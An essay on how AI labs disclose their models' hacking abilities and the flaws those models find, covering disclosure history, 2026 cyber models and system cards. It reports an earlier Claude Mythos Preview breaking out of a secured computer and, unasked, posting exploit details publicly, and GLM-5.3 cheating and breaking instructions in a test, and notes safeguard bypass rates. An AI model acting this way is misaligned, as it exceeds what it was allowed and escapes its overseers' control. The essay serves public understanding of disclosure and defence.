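# How AI labs disclose their models' hacking abilities and the software flaws they find

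## Software flaws, hacking ability and what there is to disclose

Large AI models can now read the code of widely used programs, find flaws that nobody had reported, and write working attacks based on them. The most capable models come from a few companies, usually called labs, chiefly OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google. A lab with a new model has to decide how much to publish about the model's hacking ability, whom to tell first, and what to do about the flaws the model found in other people's software during testing. Security researchers argued over many of these questions decades before the labs faced them, and the labs have borrowed their vocabulary and many of their customs.

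### The basic terms

A door lock can illustrate the vocabulary. Suppose a company has sold a lock to a million households, and a design mistake lets anyone open it with a piece of plastic of the right shape. The mistake is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker could use to do something the owner does not allow. The piece of plastic is an *exploit*, which in software is a working program or procedure that uses a vulnerability to cause harm or gain control. The lock company corresponds to the *maintainer*, the person or group responsible for a piece of software, also called a *vendor* if it is a company. The vulnerability is a *zero-day* until the company knows about it and has a remedy, so named because the maker has had no days to fix it. The replacement part the company later sends its customers is a *patch*, and the time before they install it is the *patch gap*. A public register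 gives the mistake a number so that locksmiths and insurers can be sure they are discussing the same one. In software this is the CVE number, from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue.

The comparison fails for exploits, because anyone can copy a program for free, whereas a burglar has to cut the plastic and walk to the house. The security technologist Bruce Schneier made this point in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001), which is still a good guide to the subject. Once a skilled person has written an attack tool, people with no skill can use it, and Schneier wrote that this is when the danger rises most sharply. The patch reduces the danger but never eliminates it, because many computers remain unpatched.

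### One skill for repair and for attack

Defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and the surest way to judge how serious it is is by trying what an attacker would try. Shao (2026) explained in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that researchers test a server's defences by trying to break in, and that criminals can use the same methods. Skills and tools that serve both purposes are called *dual-use*. The problem is older than AI. Schneier recalled that people vilified the programmer Dan Farmer for writing SATAN, a tool that looked for weaknesses in networks, but that by 2001 vulnerability assessment tools were normal products for administrators.

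The overlap is greater in AI models because they can learn to hack without anyone intending it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's security researchers reported that they had not trained Claude Mythos Preview specifically to find or exploit vulnerabilities. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at patching vulnerabilities.

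However, skill at repair and skill at attack need not improve at the same pace. A month earlier, Anthropic had described its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In one test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181, so any reassurance a lab could take from a model that was good mainly at repair lasted one model generation.

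Mythos Preview also lowered the skill needed to make an exploit. The unskilled attacker Schneier described in 2001 still needed someone skilled to write one. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a serious vulnerability and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

It is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more from these models. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, citing the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input and watch for crashes. When fuzzers were new, people feared they would help attackers. Attackers did use them, but they are now a standard part of defence. The precedent is encouraging but not very close, since a fuzzer only finds crashes and a person still has to write the exploit. Carlini and colleagues also acknowledge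 that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if labs release such models carelessly.

Dual use also causes trouble for defenders, because a model that refuses every request resembling an attack will also refuse legitimate security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described defenders facing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI has responded by training separate models that refuse less and offering them only to approved customers.

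### Capability findings and vulnerability findings

Testing a model can teach a lab about both the model and other people's software. A *capability finding* states what the model can do. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra can discover and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without a human directing each step. A *vulnerability finding* is a particular flaw in a particular program. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The flaw would have let an attacker crash machines over a network.

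The difference matters because software maintainers can patch a flaw but not a model's hacking ability. OpenBSD's maintainers have patched their flaw, and once users install the patch, publishing the details does them little harm. A model's hacking ability lasts as long as the model does, other labs may soon match it, and everyone who runs software has a reason to know about it. The usual routine for a vulnerability (report it privately, wait for the patch, then publish) therefore doesn't directly settle what a lab should say about its model.

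But labs cannot keep hacking ability and software flaws separate, because the best evidence of the ability is often the vulnerabilities a model finds. Carlini and colleagues write that their older tests had become too easy for Mythos Preview. In tests built on known vulnerabilities, the model may also remember the answer from its training data. Zero-days remove that doubt because nobody has written about them, and the lab can report them so that maintainers can fix them. The researchers therefore had the model search real open-source software (software whose code anyone may read). About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw.

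The proof this method produces is dangerous to publish. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, so the company withheld the details of the rest and acknowledged that this made some of its claims hard to verify. As a partial check, it published the results of a review in which outside contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. The team estimated that, if the pattern held, the model had found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities. But the 198 may not resemble the thousands still awaiting review, because Anthropic sends the most severe candidates to human reviewers.

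OpenAI has relied on the same kind of evidence. In August 2026 The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, listed results for the model GPT-5.6-Cyber that included three critical vulnerabilities in "a popular database" and over 400 in "a popular operating system kernel", the core program that controls a computer's hardware. Because the products are unnamed, outsiders cannot tell how serious the flaws are or whether the products' maintainers would agree that they are flaws.

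The company was more specific about its next such model, GPT-6 Cyber. According to Shao, OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox and to develop working exploits for 948 in the kernel of Linux, which runs many of the world's servers. Of those 948, 588 were previously unknown. The other 360 are weaker evidence that the model can find flaws, for the reason Carlini and colleagues gave, though writing a working exploit for a known flaw is still difficult. Readers learn more about the model when OpenAI names the projects, but they also learn, very broadly, where unpatched flaws may lie.

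### From secrecy to coordinated disclosure

The customs that labs now apply to vulnerability findings came out of a long dispute. In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw reported it privately to the vendor and did nothing more. After the Morris worm of 1988, a self-spreading program that showed how exposed the internet was, the US defence research agency DARPA funded a coordinating group called CERT, according to an archive at the University of Fribourg. CERT checked reports, alerted the vendor, and published the details only when a fix was ready. Schneier writes that this gave vendors no reason to hurry, that many flaws went unrepaired for years, and that some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public.

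Frustration with this system produced the *full disclosure* movement, whose members published what they found on open mailing lists, especially Bugtraq. Critics predicted chaos, but a 1999 article from USENIX, an association of computing professionals, noted that six years had passed without the internet collapsing. It also insisted that full disclosure meant spreading information about vulnerabilities, not publishing specific exploits. Others in the movement went further. Schneier argued that a vendor could dismiss a vague warning as unreal and a technical description as "just theoretical". He held that only demonstration code forced vendors to act and let outsiders check that the patch worked.

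The dispute intensified in 2001, when the Code Red worm attacked Microsoft's web server software. Some people blamed the security company eEye, saying its public advisory had described the flaw in too much detail. Elias Levy, Bugtraq's moderator, defended publishing such details in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil* (2001), arguing that it gives everyone a chance to close the hole. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and cited five pieces of malicious code, including Code Red, that had appeared after researchers demonstrated the underlying flaws.

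Schneier's reply described the danger from a vulnerability as a curve over time, which rises as more people learn of the flaw, jumps when someone writes an exploit, and falls as users install the patch. The area under the curve is the "window of exposure", and everyone wants it small. Advocates of secrecy try to keep the curve low by limiting who knows about the flaw, while advocates of disclosure try to shorten it by forcing the vendor to act. Which works better depends on whether attackers already know about the flaw or soon will, and whether the vendor would fix it without public pressure. Schneier thought that attackers often did know and that vendors mostly would not fix flaws unless pressed. This was a practitioner's judgement based on how vendors behaved at the time, without a count of the attacks that disclosure prevented and enabled.

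Even so, Schneier did not want everything published at once. In the same essay, he opposed handing out easy-to-use attack tools and proposed that researchers give the vendor a few weeks' notice of publication and then keep to the date. By then CERT allowed 45 days, and Microsoft was proposing 30. This compromise became normal practice as "responsible disclosure", though the more neutral *coordinated disclosure* is now the common term. The finder tells the maintainer privately first and publishes later, on agreed or announced terms. In *Debating Full Disclosure*, a 2007 post on the blog Schneier on Security, Schneier approved of this practice as long as the threat of full disclosure stays real, because vendors act on private reports when they know publication will follow.

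AI labs have since begun to find and report flaws too. In June 2025, OpenAI published a policy for reporting flaws in other people's software and said in the announcement, *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), that its systems had already found zero-days.

### GPT-2 and the staged release of a model

By then the labs had already faced the question of how to disclose a capability, in a case that had little to do with hacking. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text in fluent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam, so it published a technical paper and a much smaller version but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called this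 "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and cited the long debates about publication in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

In May 2019 OpenAI made the experiment more systematic. Under *staged release*, it would publish successively larger versions and study their effects between releases. Under *partnership-based sharing*, it gave selected researchers early access to the larger versions. According to MIT Technology Review, the February model was 8% of the full size and the next was roughly a quarter. OpenAI released the full model in November. By then, partners at Cornell University had found that readers rated its text only slightly more credible than that of the next size down, and a group at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

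That result may mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Some people doubted the decision from the start. One early response, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), made a case for releasing the model, though its author did not claim to know the right answer. OpenAI conceded that other researchers could reproduce its work. Full-disclosure advocates had always made a similar point about software flaws, that the person who finds one is rarely the only one who knows about it.

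The term borrowed from security also suited GPT-2 poorly. Coordinated disclosure gives a maintainer time to write a patch, but with GPT-2 there was no maintainer to wait for. The delay could only give researchers time to study the model and the public time to grow more wary of what it read. The analogy suits a hacking model better, since maintainers can use a delay to find and fix flaws before attackers get a similar tool.

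### The models of 2026

Anthropic made that argument on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. Carlini and colleagues reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Anthropic gave access to members of a new programme, Project Glasswing, whose launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). Nolan (2026) reported the launch the same day.

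OpenAI released specialised security models in April, June and August, and in May it set up its own programme for defenders, Daybreak. It released the August model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, on the 10th and warned in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that defenders had less and less time to prepare. Days earlier, the company had said it was delaying its next general model, GPT-6 Astra, after safety tests pointed to critical hacking abilities.

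Astra, which appeared on 3 September 2026, was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical", a level of hacking ability that requires stronger protections under its safety rules. OpenAI put it on general sale with safeguards, whereas the developer of Mythos Preview had kept that model from the public five months earlier because of its hacking ability. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reported that Daybreak organisations would get Astra first and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers within days, while the strongest hacking capabilities would stay with a small group of trusted testers. The two companies describe hacking abilities in different terms, so the dates alone do not show which model was better at hacking.

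GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November 2026. OpenAI built it to find vulnerabilities and develop exploits, said that it outperforms Astra on most security tasks, and offered it at first to a few approved customers. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, also describes the model as trained to stay within the limits that researchers set. Shao reported that researchers in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol, then among the best models for such work, had exploited less than a fifth as many Linux vulnerabilities. Such totals depend on how long and how hard people ran each model as well as on the models themselves. By November Google was also giving vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual restrictions on hacking. Anthropic's programme has since moved to a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

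## Which information helps an attacker

When OpenAI and Anthropic announced these models, they published scores, costs and counts of flaws, but withheld the details of most flaws. Whether they withheld the right information depends on what an attacker could do with each piece of it.

### Hazardous disclosures

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "information hazard" to the risk that spreading true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished many kinds, including data hazards, which come from specifics such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, and idea hazards, which come from a general idea even without the details needed to carry it out. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a fact that was already available, singling it out from many less useful ones. By Bostrom's definition, a map of a city's water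 mains is an information hazard, although the city may have good reasons to publish it.

A lab deciding what to publish needs to identify *hazardous disclosures*, which give some attacker an ability they would not soon have had anyway and whose harm exceeds their value to defenders. Both conditions draw on Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). If an attacker would get the knowledge even without the publication, which they call *counterfactual possession*, publishing it changes little. Attackers must also be able to use what they read, so those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A ready-made exploit extends this zone to people with hardly any skill.

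A lab cannot show that a publication is harmless by pointing out that the best government hackers already know its contents, because many weaker attackers may not. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against this kind of selective argument.

"Soon" is most usefully measured against the time defenders need. Suppose a lab publishes a flaw, users take 60 days to install the fix, and attackers would have found the flaw by themselves after 200 days. Publication then adds 60 days of danger. If attackers would have found it after ten days, publication adds only ten. If no fix exists, the added danger lasts until attackers would have found the flaw themselves. This calculation treats the 60 days as fixed, but publication often makes people patch faster, which is a benefit to defenders.

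The value of equally detailed information varies a great deal between fields. Shevlane and Dafoe cite a computer security researcher who showed in 2003 that someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out its master key. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. The flaw was expensive to fix because owners would have had to replace locks by hand all over the world, whereas a software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research harms security more often than publishing software flaws does. But they were thinking mostly of misuse that exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, so their conclusion applies only partly to models that can hack.

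The definition also counts only security benefits. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately did the same, while noting that openness helps outsiders hold labs to account. A lab may therefore have good reason to publish a test result that doesn't help defenders, because the public ought to know what the lab has built.

### From a general claim to a working exploit

The table arranges what a lab could publish from the least specific to the most specific.

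| What the lab publishes | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| That the ability exists | A reason to prepare | A reason to build or obtain a similar model |
| How strong it is | An idea of which systems are at risk, and how urgently | An idea of which targets are worth trying |
| The setup and budget behind the result | A way to search their own software, and the likely price | The same for other people's software |
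| Which product is affected | A chance to watch the product closely or take it offline | A much smaller area to search |
| The technical detail of a flaw | Enough to write a fix, check one, or look for similar mistakes | A large part of the work of attacking unpatched machines |
| A working exploit | Proof that the flaw is serious, and a test for the patch | An attack that takes little skill |

The most general statements help defenders mainly by warning them. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), urged policymakers to treat such models as a national security risk that required urgent action. The Idaho National Laboratory drew on the same announcement to argue that defenders may not be able to stay ahead of attackers by digital skill alone. Such a warning is less useful to people who already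 know about the risk, and IAPS pointed out that models had shown sophisticated hacking abilities throughout 2025. Even so, the announcement evidently prompted some institutions to call for action.

A measurement of a model's hacking ability is more useful to defenders than to attackers, particularly if it includes the model's limits. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* described tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. In three of ten attempts, it also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. AISI advised organisations to install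 updates promptly, control access and keep thorough logs. An attacker could also conclude from these results, as most already knew, that poorly defended networks make the best targets.

The name of a flawed product helps an attacker more when the product is small and little known. When OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had found hundreds of unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, attackers learned little about where to look, since the kernel is enormous and everyone assumes it has flaws. For a small program, the name might be nearly enough to find the flaws, because someone with a capable model could search all of the code cheaply.

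A working exploit for a flaw that everyone has patched does less harm than the name of a small program with an unpatched flaw, so the most specific information is not always the most dangerous. Which information in the table is useful also depends on the reader. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that scientific insights help actors who are already highly capable, while code helps weaker ones who could not have written it themselves. They also discuss the release of a trained model, which goes beyond anything in the table because it gives people the ability itself.

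Capable models also narrow the gaps between the rows. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic reported that, with suitable supporting software, Mythos Preview could turn vulnerabilities into exploits without any human help. For an attacker with such a model, a technical description may be almost as useful as the exploit. As these models spread, more attackers can use a given disclosure, but more of them could also have found the flaw without it.

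### The argument for withholding

Withholding a piece of information is justified only if attackers would read it, could not get it elsewhere, and could act on it before defenders do.

Some historical evidence, such as the five pieces of malicious code that Microsoft's Scott Culp listed in 2001, supports the claim that attackers read what researchers publish. One objection is that an attacker who has read about a flaw still has much to do before harming anyone. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) described how the research group Epoch AI used the Chinese model GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could copy files from the computers of visitors using Firefox. A criminal with the same exploit would still have to get victims to visit the page, and Lambert stressed that finding an exploit is one step among several. Saxe made a related point in *GLM-5.2,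 not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, arguing that no single difficult task holds back most of the criminal economy. On that view, one more published flaw changes little. The objection is weaker for detailed disclosures, because one skilled reader can use them to write a tool for everyone else. Shevlane and Dafoe add that even a publication without code often leads to further work that makes it easier to apply.

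The claim that attackers could not get the information elsewhere is harder to defend. In 2019 two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 and published their version, partly to show that withholding the original was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers deciding whether to publish should consider the chance that attackers will discover the information themselves, but not the chance that another research group will publish it. If every group reasoned that others would publish anyway, all of them would publish. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

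Their rule conflicts with part of the definition above, because an attacker who can download a rival lab's model next month will soon have the ability no matter what the first lab does. I think a lab can respect both if it uses its rivals' progress to estimate how long secrecy will be useful, but not as permission to publish today. Defenders have to plan for the models that rivals release, whether or not the rivals should have released them.

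The last premise, that attackers can act before defenders do, depends on how quickly a fix reaches users. The operator of a website can fix it for everyone at once, while the maker of a downloaded program has to wait for people to update. Maintainers had patched only a tiny share of Mythos Preview's findings by April, which suggests that defenders are slow even with help.

The objection to secrecy is that it also slows defenders. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3, argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, welcomed the head start that restricted access gives large companies but noted that these companies rely on code from independent maintainers, who do not have corporate defence budgets. This is a strong objection to withholding a model or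 a method, but a much weaker one to withholding an unpatched flaw from the public, as long as the finder has told the maintainer, who is best placed to fix it.

### How quickly open models catch up

How long attackers would have to wait without a lab's help depends largely on *open-weight* models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. A company can monitor and ban users of a model that runs only on its own computers, but once the weights are public, it cannot do this for copies that other people run or take those copies back.

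AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the delay. The institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks at four difficulty levels, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, matched a closed model released five months before it. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The open models were also cheaper to run. An attempt at the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model.

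CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. Both governments' testers were comparing GLM-5.2 with models from before April. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the much larger jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

GLM-5.3 came within about five months of that jump. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. By Z.ai's figures, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on a test of writing exploits. Z.ai withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, then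 released them under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) summarizes the result for security teams.

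There are reasons to be careful with these results. CyberGym uses known flaws, so a model may remember some of the answers. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in tests by the company Irregular, GLM-5.3 carried out multi-stage attacks but broke its instructions in a separate evaluation. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had argued in April that such abilities would spread, so it had an interest in finding that they had. Fasano and colleagues also cite an assessment by CAISI, which found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, but this does not establish how close it came to Mythos Preview.

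Even if GLM-5.3 is somewhat weaker than Anthropic's tests suggest, by September anyone who could afford to run it could probably have found some of the flaws that Anthropic kept secret in April. Keeping a model's findings secret appears to give defenders a head start of months, so its value depends on how they use that time. Fasano and colleagues write that trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, though that figure doesn't measure how many maintainers have fixed.

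### What the Mythos Preview post explained and omitted

Anthropic's technical post of 7 April 2026 is a good test of the definition because Carlini and colleagues published information at nearly every level in the table. They announced the model's hacking ability and gave scores for it. They described in general terms how they had run the searches and what these had cost. Besides the OpenBSD search, they ran the model several hundred times on FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service relies on, for roughly $10,000. They explained patched flaws at length but withheld the names and details for nearly all the unpatched ones. For some of these, they published short codes that would let them prove later what they had found.

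Their choice of which patched flaws to explain looks mostly sound. The FFmpeg flaw had survived 16 years of review and automated testing, so finding it was good evidence of the model's ability, and they thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The OpenBSD flaw was riskier to explain, because some owners may not yet have installed the patch. But OpenBSD's code is public, and a skilled attacker could have studied the patch. The explanation mainly helped less skilled readers, who could at worst use the flaw to crash machines.

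Carlini and colleagues handled unpatched flaws less strictly than the policy suggests. They wrote that many more FFmpeg flaws were still going through private disclosure, and they listed some of the components where the model had found problems. They also described an unpatched flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart on a shared computer. They did not name the product, but they gave its general type, the kind of mistake and what an attacker could do with it. Relatively few products fit that description. In both cases an attacker learned that a search would succeed, though not exactly where to look. I would worry more about the virtual machine monitor because FFmpeg was already an obvious target, even though Mythos Preview had failed to write a working exploit for the monitor. The post would have been nearly as strong as evidence if it had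 left out the product's type.

A broader worry is that the announcement itself showed competitors what to aim for. A company that knows a goal is reachable can spend money on it without fearing a dead end, so an idea can be hazardous even without its details. Carlini and colleagues also disclosed that their setup was simple and that they had used it in earlier searches, from which competitors could infer that the ability lay mostly in the model. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai later presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted access that Mythos stood for, so the announcement clearly influenced at least how the company presented its model.

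Still, only people able to train a large model could act on the bare fact, and they had other reasons to try. Hacking scores had been rising for more than a year. GLM-5.2 came out ten weeks after the post and matched Opus 4.6, so Z.ai was probably far along by April. The post also contained little about how to train such a model. Anthropic had not aimed for the ability, whereas Z.ai trained for it. The announcement may have given Z.ai a clearer goal, but I doubt that it saved it much time. Silence would not have kept the ability secret either, since Anthropic was giving the model to its launch partners and about 40 other organisations.

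Other critics thought the post and the publicity around it were too alarming. Lambert argued in the autumn of 2026 that if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no sudden change in the level of risk. Lambert's evidence was that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. After a later run of critical vulnerability disclosures in widely used software, which some called "Black October", Lambert wrote on 30 October that "fine" might have been the wrong word, but largely stood by the argument. Saxe thought people were alarmed about the wrong model, because criminals can run GLM-5.2 privately with no guardrails.

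Neither criticism shows that the post helped attackers. If Lambert was right in the first place, Anthropic overstated the danger, and the harm was misdirected attention. Anthropic's defenders can reply that governments were slow to prepare even with the warning. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described political infighting and confusion over how to measure AI risk in the same week that leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance said AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats.

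By the definition, most of the post was not hazardous when Anthropic published it. The general description of the searches is the part most likely to become hazardous later. In April it was of little use to an attacker without a model as strong as Mythos Preview. Since GLM-5.3 appeared, attackers have had a model nearly that strong, and Anthropic cannot withdraw what it published. A lab describing its methods has to consider the models attackers will have in six months as well as the ones they have now.

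## What system cards say about hacking ability, and what they leave out

Along with its technical post about Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a *system card*, the document in which a lab reports a model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards. Labs usually publish one when they release a model. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview was Anthropic's first for a model it did not put on general sale. Seven of its roughly 245 pages cover hacking.

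Google calls the same kind of document a *model card*. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, describes them as "simple, structured overviews" of how the company designed and evaluated a model. Google also publishes a longer safety report for some of its most capable models.

Some outside groups read these documents closely to compare the labs. In *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recorded which hacking abilities companies had tested, how much of their methods they had described, and on which pages. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an analysis of documents from four companies, proposes a stricter standard, under which an outsider should be able to follow a card from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the safeguards, and finally to the remaining risk. Otherwise the reader gets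 only a summary of the lab's own judgement. This standard is hard to meet for hacking, because the measured behaviour may be a successful attack on software that nobody has patched.

### The tests in the Mythos Preview card

Anthropic's easiest test was Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from *capture-the-flag* competitions, in which players break into specially built systems to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic ran 35 of them because of infrastructure limits and gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at each. The model succeeded every time. Anthropic concluded that Cybench is no longer informative enough about the best models, and it was considering whether to keep reporting results from such contests.

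CyberGym is closer to ordinary security work. In each of its 1,507 tasks, the model gets a general description of a known flaw in a real open-source program and has to find and trigger that flaw. With one attempt per task, Mythos Preview scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.65 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model.

The most revealing test used crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. Mozilla, the browser's developer, fixed the underlying flaws in version 148. Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 categories and gave each model five attempts per category, 250 in all, to turn them into a working exploit. A model earned full marks for running its own code and half marks for partial control. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer, so even an exploit that earned full marks would not have worked as an attack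 on someone using Firefox.

Mythos Preview did far better than the older models, but nearly all its successes relied on the same two flaws, whichever category it had started from. The 250 attempts were therefore much less varied than they appear. Anthropic noticed this and reran the test without those two flaws. Mythos Preview still came first, and Sonnet 4.6 improved. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic guessed that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two best flaws in the first test but wasted its effort on them because it could not exploit them. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and not reliably. I find this count more informative than the success rate because it shows how widely the skill applied.

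Anthropic also gave an early version of the model to outside testers. They used private *cyber ranges*, simulated networks with weaknesses that real ones often have, such as outdated software and reused passwords. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one from start to finish. It also completed a simulated attack on a company network, which the testers estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. They concluded that the model could attack at least small company networks with weak security and no active defenders.

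The testers also reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a range that simulated industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches. These failures are useful to defenders because they suggest that ordinary precautions still worked. But the model's results were still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so a higher limit might have changed them.

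Anthropic did not name these testers. In the same card, it named METR and Epoch AI, two research organisations that tested the model before release. In 2025 it had also named a hacking tester, Pattern Labs, on its *Frontier Red Team* page. Readers who don't know who the testers are can't judge their experience or ask them whether the summary is fair. The UK's AI Security Institute published its own results for the model, which partly makes up for this.

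### What Anthropic chose to put in the card

All the scored tests in the cyber chapter used known flaws or artificial systems, so Anthropic could publish the results without exposing anyone's unpatched software. It gave total scores without listing the programs on which the model did well, and it described the cyber ranges only by the general kinds of weakness in them, so attackers learned almost nothing they could use.

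The chapter makes the model look less remarkable than Anthropic believed it was. A rise from 0.67 to 0.83 on CyberGym looks like steady progress. Anthropic called the model a "step-change" because of the zero-days it had found and exploited, but the chapter gives no figures for these and refers readers to the separate technical post. Someone who reads only the card therefore sees the weaker evidence for the decision to restrict the model.

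The chapter also contains little about safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it monitored three categories of request, from clearly malicious ones, such as writing a computer worm, to mostly harmless ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities. The chapter gives no figure for how often the monitors miss misuse. Anthropic did not automatically block any of these requests from the approved partners, so the monitors could only alert people to misuse.

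Some of the best evidence about hacking is outside the cyber chapter. In the alignment chapter, which covers whether a model acts as its developers intend, Anthropic reported that testers asked an earlier version of Mythos Preview to break out of a secured computer and send a message to a researcher. The model did so and then, without being asked, posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites. A security specialist who read only the cyber chapter would have missed this incident.

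Anthropic gave Mythos Preview no formal rating for hacking. In a footnote, it stated that its decision to withhold the model did not follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that sets out when it must strengthen its safeguards. Readers had to judge how serious the hacking results were from the description and the company's actions. OpenAI, by contrast, gives each new model a level on a published scale.

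### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a lab's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. Both are meant to track the risk of "severe harm", by which OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are badly hurt, or that the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars.

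OpenAI rates a model High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model could do this by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Such a model could make existing kinds of attack much more common. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before releasing it.

There are also two ways to reach Critical. A model with suitable tools might develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. (A *hardened* system has added protections against attack.) Or it might invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI worries that one person or group could then cause a catastrophe, for example by hacking military or industrial systems. At this level,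 the company must have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model.

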